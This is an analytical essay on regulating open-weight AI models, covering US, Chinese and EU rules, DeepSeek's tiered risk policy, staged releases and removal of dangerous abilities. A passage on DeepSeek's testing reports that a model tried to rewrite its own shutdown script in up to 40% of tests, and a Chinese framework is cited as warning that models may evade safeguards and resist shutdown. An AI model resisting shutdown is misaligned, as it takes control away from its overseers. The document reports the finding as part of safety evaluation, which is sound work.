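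American export controls cover technology as well as goods, so a company may need a licence to share a controlled technology with foreigners. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls to model weights. According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, exporting the weights of a closed model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP to any country would have required a licence.

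The rule exempted any "published" model, which in export law means one that the public can get and pass on without restriction. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, argues that every open-weight model qualifies automatically and calls the rule largely symbolic. An American company would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights privately to a data centre abroad, but it could have put the same file on Hugging Face for anyone to download. The threshold was about twice the training compute of the most advanced models of the time, and no open-weight model had come near it when the government rescinded the rule in May 2025.

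The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic was much stricter, because it treated foreigners' access to a hosted model as an export that needed a licence. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. That summer, a researcher in Paris or Delhi could download Kimi K3 more easily than they could use Mythos.

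In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published by the legal site Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work on open weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

The government could restrict a model's release by acting on its developer before publication. If it sent an American company an order like the one Anthropic received, and the order survived in court, it would restrict only that model. It would not bind a Chinese developer.

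The US government could also restrict hosting. Most business use of a model as large as K3 goes through cloud companies, many of them American. Graham and Xu note in *Kimi's Tightrope* that the government could block the contracts that Moonshot's licence requires of these companies. DeepSeek's permissive licences require no contract, so the government would have to ban the hosting itself. Neither approach would do much to restrict a model that fits on one graphics chip, because its users don't need a host.

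### What Washington considered after Kimi K3

Parts of the Trump administration wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models well before K3. In summer 2025, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules based on its powers over supply chains, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, a summary of Axios reporting in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Officials also considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, according to The Week's *AI*. Colleagues who worried about harming innovation blocked these efforts.

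Moonshot's K3 revived the prospect of American sanctions and trade restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" on the same day that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models, according to Lawfare. The Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, mainly limits what Americans may supply to a listed company. On its own, it would cut Moonshot off from American technology but wouldn't stop anyone from downloading K3. Treasury sanctions generally bar Americans from doing business with a company, so they would also end Moonshot's hosting agreements in the United States.

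*Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, describes a third option, which is to bar American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models. Officials also discussed which models federal agencies could use.

None of this would have stopped Moonshot from publishing, but the company would have lost American customers and hosting fees. Restrictions on hosting and use could therefore slow publication by making it less profitable.

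On 22 July the startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter against cutting off access. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted, followed two days later. Without mentioning China, its signatories ask for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared training data and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models".

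OpenAI signed that letter, although the New York Times reported that it and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Anthropic did not sign, but on 28 July it joined Nvidia in opposing blanket bans and asked regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports. The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

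### Testing and procurement

An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review before release. On 4 August, officials told the leading American companies that the programme would not include open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) describes the exclusion as covering all open models, "at least for now". But nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open models.

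The exclusion matters less for Chinese models than the headlines suggested. A voluntary programme could not have forced Moonshot to submit anything, and government testers can download published weights without permission, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, already does. National Law Review reports that in May CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, and in July it judged GLM-5.2 to be level with an American model released about six months earlier. Testing after publication can inform American users about a model, but it comes too late to keep a dangerous one from spreading.

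Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a policy of technical defences, procurement bans and support for American models. In a report published on 20 November and covered by The Record, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommend barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing the models later would take years. They name DoorDash, which had signed the July letter, among the companies that use Chinese models. The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress or an agency adopts them, and even then they would restrict the use of the models, not their publication.

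The possibility that the terms will change later is a better reason for concern about Chinese models than anything in K3's weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's telecoms strategy. In this account, China gives the weights away, sells the products around them, and gains leverage from the resulting dependency. The comparison is imperfect, since a customer who has downloaded a model can keep it whatever Beijing decides, whereas a telecoms network needs its supplier for parts and updates. But the customer does depend on China for the next version. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) opposes both a ban and ignoring the security risks.

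### Disclosure duties in California and the EU

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a report on each new model's intended uses and limitations when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law applies to open weights because letting other people download a model counts as releasing it, but a developer that makes the required disclosures may publish a model of any size.

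The European Union's AI Act has a threshold ten times lower. The Act covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever their developers are based. Providers must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for the companies that build on their models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers that release models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties.

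That exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider can contest the presumption. If it stands, an open-weight developer has the same duties as a closed one, and must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against attack and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

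K3's estimated pre-training compute is at or above that threshold, so the presumption probably applies to it. DeepSeek-V3's is well below it. K3 would have had trouble claiming the exemption anyway, because Moonshot requires a separate commercial agreement from companies that sell hosted access. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence that requires such an agreement for some uses does not count as open-source.

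A developer whose model is above the EU's fixed threshold may still publish the weights, but the duty to reduce risks could in practice prevent it from doing so. A closed developer can respond to a bad test result by adding filters or monitoring its users, but neither protects a model that people run on their own machines. If the danger is serious enough, withholding the weights may be the only adequate measure. The Act also lets the Commission have a model withdrawn or recalled, which would remove K3 from European clouds but would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

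### China's draft export controls

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that he also warned in the speech about how AI was advancing. Around that time, the commerce ministry was reportedly talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) about limits on sending training data and model weights abroad, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*.

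On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI. The catalogue can be a powerful tool. China added algorithms to it in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

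The most detailed analysis is ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Under its interpretation, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of any large model that passes one of three thresholds. Core technology includes the weights, source code, architecture design and training methods.

| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 | Type |
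|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP of training compute | None; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 | Fixed |
| 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max | Fixed |
| World top ten in a public evaluation | Depends on the ranking | Moving |

The compute threshold is the same as California's and has no effect yet. Chinese developers would reach it in about a year if the compute used in their largest training runs grew fivefold annually, as it has for frontier runs, and in about 21 months if it grew 2.5-fold annually.

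The parameter threshold matters now because Chinese developers' mixture-of-experts models have many parameters relative to the compute they use. K3 is well over the parameter limit but probably uses at most a third of the compute limit. DeepSeek and Z.ai have models of about a trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed the parameter limit. Alibaba has announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion. A developer could also deliberately stay just below the 2 trillion limit, since parameter count is a design choice.

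The top-ten test is the vaguest. It covers rankings by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testers on overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other measures, but doesn't name any ranking. A cheap but popular model, such as DeepSeek's V4 Flash, could therefore need a licence without being near the frontier. A model could also need one because it ranked among the world's safest.

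Reports disagree about how these tests fit together. According to The Straits Times, the controls apply to models that were trained on "important data" and also pass a size or ranking threshold. Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, writes that meeting either test is enough. Chinese regulators define important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. If the controls apply only to models trained on such data, they could cover far fewer models, but officials would have a lot of discretion over which ones.

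### An automatic licence for open releases

The ministry says the restrictions will barely affect open releases. A company that wants to open-source a covered model would get an automatic licence, which the ministry's spokesperson says would essentially let it export the model as soon as it files. Technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers would be outside the controls. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* carries the same assurances in English. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through apps and programming interfaces without a licence.

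Under the draft, installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers would count as an export. A developer that had kept the weights private would need an ordinary licence to do this, while one that had published them would get automatic approval. The draft therefore favours publication over private sales of the weights abroad. Unlike Washington's June order, it does not treat use of a hosted model as an export.

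The draft would ban outright the export of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and would restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. If officials applied the ban to general-purpose models that can write such code, an automatic licence wouldn't help, because prohibited exports can't be licensed. The ban would then set a fixed limit, based on a dangerous ability, on which models could be exported. However, the ban may be meant only for specialised hacking tools, and the ministry says that most AI technology will remain free to export.

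The draft is not in force, and its public consultation ran until 15 November. But under a temporary system that took effect on 16 October, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the new catalogue is final. They judge for themselves whether a release is covered. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a system in earlier revisions and thinks the government is collecting data to decide what to license. A company could not avoid registration by moving abroad, because transferring control of the technology to a foreign owner must also be registered.

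Registration doesn't seem to have stopped releases. *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week. The news came from a social media account run by the state broadcaster, so it shows that the government wanted developers to know that publication was still allowed. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, while the temporary system was in force.

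The draft could even raise the pace of releases in the short run. ChinaTalk notes that because public technology is exempt, developers have a reason to release large models before the rules become final. The longer-term risk is that the government could end automatic licensing without a new law. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a demonstration that Beijing can stop releases when it wants to.

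If it did, the thresholds would behave differently. The size and compute limits would stay where they are until officials changed them, though the commerce ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue as the field advances. The top-ten limit would shift with the competition, including closed models. Each strong closed model that an American company released would push Chinese models down the rankings and leave more of them free to be published. If American companies held back their best models, as Anthropic has said it will, Chinese models would rise into the top ten and need licences. A safety pause in the United States could therefore lower the capability level at which Chinese models need licences, even if Beijing did not change its rules.

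### Should governments review weights before publication?

Americans debating the issue confuse a proposal to restrict models because they are Chinese with one to restrict models because they are dangerous. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has complained about Chinese models, suggesting they violate American rules, but he is best known in this debate for the second proposal. According to The Straits Times, he wants mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. The August decision was a setback for that position.

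The main argument for Amodei's proposed targeted limit is that publication is irreversible. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* adds that any reason for the government to check the safety controls of closed models applies equally to open models.

Reviewers could test an open model with its safeguards removed and ask whether it would give serious help to an attacker. This would answer the common objection that such a review is pointless because people can strip the safeguards from some open models within minutes, which is a good objection to testing with the safeguards on. The standard would then be stricter than for closed models, which get credit for their filters and monitoring. A single rule for both would therefore set a lower limit for open weights. The difference in risk probably justifies that, but it would not be the equal treatment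 that "open and closed alike" suggests.

The harder problem is that an American review law would bind Meta, Nvidia and Amazon but not Moonshot, which could go on publishing from Beijing. Washington could keep an unreviewed Chinese model off American clouds, but not off the internet. The best American open-weight models already trail the best Chinese ones, and a review that delayed only American releases would widen the gap. Mandatory review would limit what people can download only if China adopted something similar. Parallel rules are possible, since the Chinese ministry cites one of the same dangers, malicious code reaching non-state groups. But its draft would approve open releases automatically, which is far from a safety review.

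National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross objects to regulation in general, and said at a conference in August that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. That is a fair criticism of fixed thresholds, but a review that tests each model for specific abilities would stay useful longer.

The industry letter makes the broadest case against limits. Its signatories concede that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure.

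The comparison with open-source software is the weakest part. A programmer can spot a mistake by reading source code, but nobody can read a model's billions or trillions of weights that way. Outsiders can still test an open model thoroughly, which is valuable.

The argument about defenders is much better because a real case supports it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) accepts that open-weight models lack the guardrails of closed ones, but argues that guardrails can also be a security problem. Its example is Hugging Face, which had to turn to GLM-5.2 because closed models' guardrails did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one.

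If closed developers gave vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, that would help companies approved in advance, but a company under attack may not have time to apply. The Hugging Face case is weaker as an argument for publishing frontier models. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the best closed models by CAISI's estimate, and a capability limit on published models set somewhat above it would have left Hugging Face just as well defended. A fixed limit would become a problem for defenders later, once attackers had models far above it.

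Brookings also compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It blames those tariffs for higher prices and less innovation at home while Chinese cars gained ground elsewhere. This is a strong argument against restricting models by country, but it has little bearing on a review that applied the same test to everyone. The Atlantic Council adds that it isn't clear how a country-based ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues more broadly that government favouring one type of model is a greater risk than open models themselves.

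Both camps have money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to cheap open models, while Nvidia and the hosting startups Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, which all signed the letter, profit from them. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and mostly about money and market power.

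### A schedule for American releases

American companies have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats and distillation without being sued for colluding. In *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, suggests granting this protection only to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version has passed an independent risk evaluation.

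The authors think developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so nobody can plan around them. A schedule would fix that, and regular American releases would also lower prices by giving hosts more models to compete on. The plan does not require anyone to publish a frontier model. The American weights released under it would be less capable than the best closed models, and any version that the evaluation showed to be too dangerous would be held back.

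The evaluation would limit how capable a model participating companies could publish. A test for particular dangerous abilities would set a fixed limit, while a rule to publish each model a set time after its closed release would let the limit rise with the frontier. The length of that delay would matter more to downstream users than how regular the releases were. Chinese developers usually publish weights within two weeks of announcing a model, so if American weights arrived reliably but a year late, those users would still have a better Chinese model to download.

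A company will also turn down the safe harbour if it expects to lose more from cheaper copies of its own models than it gains from legal cooperation. Closed developers, who fear distillation enough to keep even their older models private, have the most to lose. The proposal could make American open releases more frequent, but the companies with the strongest models are the least likely to accept it.

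## When do developers withhold weights on safety grounds?

Developers have occasionally withheld weights for safety reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Meta with Muse Spark, but they have usually decided one model at a time. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a rule for all its future releases, the "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary". If a new model matches the best closed models at something dangerous, DeepSeek will keep the weights private unless it can document a margin of safety.

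The policy has not yet led to any model being withheld. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek did not name any system it intends to hold back.

### DeepSeek's three levels

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the 12-page document. DeepSeek restates its commitment to open weights, arguing that they speed up research, let outsiders inspect models, keep users' data on their own machines and make defenders less dependent on any single provider.

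It then lists four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological threats
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model

DeepSeek probably had European regulators partly in mind, since the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models has a list nearly identical to DeepSeek's, and "systemic risk" is a term from the AI Act. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also drew on a Chinese framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

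DeepSeek gives each model a level in each area by comparing it with other companies' models.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the global frontier | A red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without service-level filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
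| L3 | At or above the global frontier | A red-line analysis that documents a margin of safety, and the committee's approval |

A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek would consider unacceptable. The margin of safety is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after the company applies its safeguards.

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the levels don't depend on overall benchmark rankings. Reaching the frontier in one area, such as hacking, is enough to put a model at L3, even if it trails the leaders on most tests.

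The L3 limit therefore moves with the frontier, but a model that reaches the frontier can still be released if it stays well short of the red line. The red lines stay fixed until DeepSeek changes them.

If a rival publishes a model that is better at hacking, DeepSeek's next model may drop from L2 to L1, the lowest level, and no longer need a red-line analysis, although its own abilities haven't changed. The reasoning is that a weaker model adds little to what attackers can already download. That makes sense for one release, but it makes DeepSeek's caution depend partly on how careful its competitors are. DeepSeek says it will record each model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, which might fix the problem if the company acts on those records.

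### Testing what people will actually download

DeepSeek will switch off the filters on its servers when it tests every model it plans to publish, because those filters don't come with the weights, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026).

The tests cover what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether available safeguards reduce the risk enough. DeepSeek treats a model that readily deceives people differently from one that can but shows no tendency to.

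DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. Testing only the hosted service, which has the filters, would have understated how often the model does this.

Testing a model with its filters off shows what an ordinary downloader gets, but an attacker can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI tested for that before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, by fine-tuning the model to bring out its most dangerous abilities. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The best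 models on that test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss could add to the biological capabilities already available, but judged the addition to be small and published the model. If DeepSeek only switches off its filters, its test will be easier to pass than OpenAI's.

DeepSeek decides whether to offer hosted access separately from whether to publish the weights, so it can sell a model through its website or programming interface while withholding the weights. This is sensible for safety, because the company keeps control of a hosted model, but it also means DeepSeek can withhold weights without losing its customers.

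### A model that leads in hacking

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that is better at hacking than any open-weight model but six to seven months behind the best closed ones, the gap Epoch AI measured for GLM-5.3 in October. The model would be at L2 in cybersecurity.

DeepSeek would have to compare the model's remaining risk with its red line for cyberattacks. It would apply safeguards, preferring those that still work after someone has downloaded the weights, and test the model without filters. It would also have to consider publishing in stages. The ethics committee would then have to approve the release explicitly, whatever the model's levels in the other three areas. If it did, DeepSeek would publish the weights with a document giving the risks it had assessed, a summary of the results and its reasons for publishing.

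If DeepSeek judged the remaining risk unacceptable, it could pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek can refuse to publish a model at L2 too. At L3, the default changes, and the model stays private until DeepSeek has shown that there is a safety margin below the red line.

### How often would L3 apply?

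Judged on overall capability, L3 would not have stopped any open-weight release so far, because open-weight models have stayed months behind the best closed ones. Most would not reach L2 either, since only about 7% of the open-weight models that yaroslavvb tracked set a record. DeepSeek's main models set records more often than most, so its flagships would probably usually be at L2.

Open-weight models can come close to the frontier in single abilities. In December 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored higher than GPT-5 and level with Gemini 3 Pro on many reasoning benchmarks, according to Zhang. Reasoning is not one of DeepSeek's four risk areas, but gpt-oss came almost as close on a biology test, and DeepSeek's own R1-0528 did about as well on it. The 1.2-point gap between gpt-oss and the frontier could easily be chance. A model like gpt-oss would be at L3 in biology if DeepSeek counted a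 statistical tie as reaching the frontier, and at L2 otherwise.

Having four areas also raises the odds that a model reaches the frontier in at least one. If the chance were 10% in each area, and the areas were independent, the chance of reaching it in at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Abilities tend to improve together, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 10%.

Easy tests can also push models into L3. Once the best closed models score close to the maximum, a weaker model can match their scores without being equally capable. DeepSeek would need to keep replacing its tests with harder ones to tell the two apart.

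The frequency also depends on which closed models make up the "global frontier". ChinaTechNews describes them as leading closed models available through an API, while 刘 describes them as frontier models in controlled channels. Both descriptions seem to leave out models that companies use only internally. Mythos 5, which only approved American institutions may use, is a borderline case. DeepSeek presumably can't test it, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so DeepSeek may have to rely on scores that others publish for some of the strongest models.

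Leaving unreleased models out of the comparison makes the rule stricter. Suppose the best public closed model scores 70 on a hacking test, an unreleased one scores 80, and DeepSeek's new model scores 72. Measured against public models, DeepSeek's model is at L3 and its weights stay private by default. If the unreleased model counted, DeepSeek's model would be at L2.

L3 would therefore apply more often if American companies stopped releasing better models. An open-weight leader six to seven months behind in hacking would reach L3 after a freeze of that length if it kept improving at the same speed. Anthropic's pause alone would not amount to such a freeze. Without one, L3 will probably apply rarely over the next year, and sooner in biology than in hacking.

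### Showing that a model is safe enough

L3's exemption is hard to use honestly. Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but a model that fails a dangerous task in testing may succeed with better prompting, more attempts or further training. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that the available tests "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

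Any margin also depends on who the attacker is. Zhang argues that developers often leave this vague, and proposes that they specify an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. A model might be well below the red line for a lone beginner with a month and above it for a funded team with a year. DeepSeek could therefore document a margin for the beginner without showing whether one exists for the team.

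DeepSeek bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on an international discussion that has only just begun, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. The red lines have no fixed numerical limits, so the people applying them have a lot of discretion.

### Who checks DeepSeek's judgement

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The company can choose to invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams running the safety evaluations must be independent of those managing releases, which should help, although both answer to the same management. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* adds that the company will review the policy at least once a year.

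DeepSeek will document the margin of safety internally but has not committed to publishing the full analysis. Outsiders will see the summary that comes with the model, but they can't check how far DeepSeek believes the model is from a red line. Anyone with access to a hosted model can check part of the classification by comparing its hacking scores with those of its rivals.

刘 doubts that companies will keep safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek's commercial interests could favor either publishing or withholding. Publishing a strong model wins users and attention, which might tempt the committee to accept a thin safety margin. But other hosts undercut DeepSeek on its own models, so if it wanted to be the only seller, it could use an L3 rating as a respectable reason to withhold the weights. Without the red-line analysis, outsiders would struggle to tell whether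 caution or profit drove the decision.

DeepSeek has told outsiders little about its safety testing. In September 2025, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* cited a person familiar with the matter who said the company tested for these risks internally. Chinese companies did not publish the results of such tests at the time. Three months later, DeepSeek released V3.2 with documents that mentioned no safety tests, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that outsiders could not know whether it had run any. Commissioning Concordia was a real improvement, because the published results included unflattering ones.

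### Liang's promise

The policy also qualifies what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026. According to aif.ru's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, which relies on Russian retellings, Liang called open source an unshakeable principle and said DeepSeek would open even its most powerful models. He also said ByteDance had gained nothing visible by keeping its model closed.

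DeepSeek writes in the policy that it does not mean a move to closed source for any model. The company can keep both its founder's promise and its own rule as long as any model that reaches L3 has a documented margin. The first L3 model without one would force it to break one or the other.

The change fits a wider shift in China. In September 2026 the country's cybersecurity standards committee warned, in the third version of its AI safety framework, that the most powerful models might get around safeguards and resist being shut down. Actualno attributes DeepSeek's policy directly to this shift, though European rules and the attention its models now attract may also have influenced the company.

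### Publishing in stages

A staged release gives a developer time to watch for misuse before it publishes the full model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 as a series of increasingly large models, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

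By then, two recent master's graduates had already released what they described as a re-creation of the full model, in August. A staged release protects the public only until someone else publishes an equivalent model.

DeepSeek has good reason to consider staging releases at L2 but not at L1. People can already download something stronger than an L1 model, so delaying one achieves little. An L2 model is at least as good as any open-weight alternative, so delaying it keeps an ability from the public, though perhaps only for the few weeks before a rival catches up.

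Besides releasing smaller models first, developers can also sell a hosted version before publishing the weights, as Z.ai is doing with GLM-5.4. This lets a developer see how people try to misuse the model. But the developer is also the only seller during the hosted period, so a long one looks the same whether it serves safety or sales. Neither method helps with a danger that appears only after publication. Testers discovered only after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate although its publisher withdrew it.

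### Publishing a less dangerous version

Developers can also weaken a model's dangerous ability and then publish the weights. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to Actualno, and Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Under DeepSeek's levels, this could lower a model from L3 to L2 or L1 in cybersecurity, allowing the developer to publish its weights.

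Researchers only partly know whether removing dangerous knowledge makes a model worse at other things. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, which filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models knew much less about the subject, did no worse on unrelated ones, and resisted a good deal of retraining meant to restore the knowledge. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

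Hacking ability is probably harder to remove without weakening other skills. Finding a flaw to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it, and ordinary programming draws on that skill too. Kimi K3.1 Pro is encouraging, since it scored close to the best closed model at launch despite the missing data. But Moonshot has not published a comparison with a version trained on that data, so leaving it out could have lowered the score by anything from nothing to several points.

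*Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) describes a version of DeepSeek-R1 that Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained to avoid harmful and politically sensitive output. It scored within 1% of the original on tests of knowledge, mathematical reasoning and counterfactual writing. It blocked nearly all of 14 common kinds of malicious request but only a little over 40% of attempts to trick it, for example through role-play. The retraining taught the model to refuse requests without removing its abilities, so the small change in scores is little evidence of how removing an ability would affect performance.

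Removing a model's hacking ability lasts better than training it to refuse, but it isn't permanent. A skilled team with enough hacking data can train the ability back in, so removal mainly stops people who lack the data, skill or money. It also makes the model less useful to defenders. When Hugging Face was attacked, a version of GLM-5.2 without hacking skills might have been as little help as the closed models that refused.

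## Would a ceiling on frontier releases mean fewer releases?

A ceiling would probably not reduce the number of open-weight releases much at first, because few of them come near the frontier. Of the ten releases that Raschka covers from January and February 2026, only Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5 set a new overall high for open-weight models. Two of the others, Nanbeige 4.1 and Tiny Aya, have about 3 billion parameters and can run on an ordinary computer. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) covers 15 releases from June and July, starting with a voice model of 556 million parameters.

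Over a longer period, the number depends on what developers do when they can't publish their strongest models.

### Five possible responses

Developers could respond to a ceiling in at least five ways:

- publish a smaller, older or weakened version instead
- publish the same model later
- give up large training runs
- leave publication to a developer or country that the rule doesn't reach
- crowd together just below the limit

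If a developer publishes a smaller model in place of a frontier one, its number of releases stays the same or rises. Alibaba never published the weights of Qwen3-Max, which has a trillion parameters, but that barely affected its total. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use about 1,500 open language models, counts 66 models in the Qwen3 family. In February 2026 Alibaba published Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters and beat Qwen3-Max on every benchmark Raschka reproduces. A limit of 500 billion parameters would have blocked Qwen3-Max but allowed the stronger Qwen3.5.

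Older models are a less likely substitute. The Manhattan Institute attributes American companies' reluctance to publish them partly to fear of distillation, and a ceiling wouldn't remove that fear.

Publishing later lowers the number only once. A developer that publishes six models a year and has to hold each one for four months publishes four in the first year and six in every year after that. Under a moving ceiling, the length of the wait is

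added wait = months the ceiling trails the frontier − months the model trails it

Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best closed model when Moonshot published the weights. A ceiling six months behind the frontier would have delayed its release by about four months, and a ceiling one month behind would not have affected it. Under a fixed ceiling, a model above the limit could not be released until somebody changed the rule.

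Some developers might not bother to publish a model that had waited four months, because dozens of newer ones would have come out by then. Lambert wrote in February 2026 that the chance of anyone trying a typical open model even once was falling month by month.

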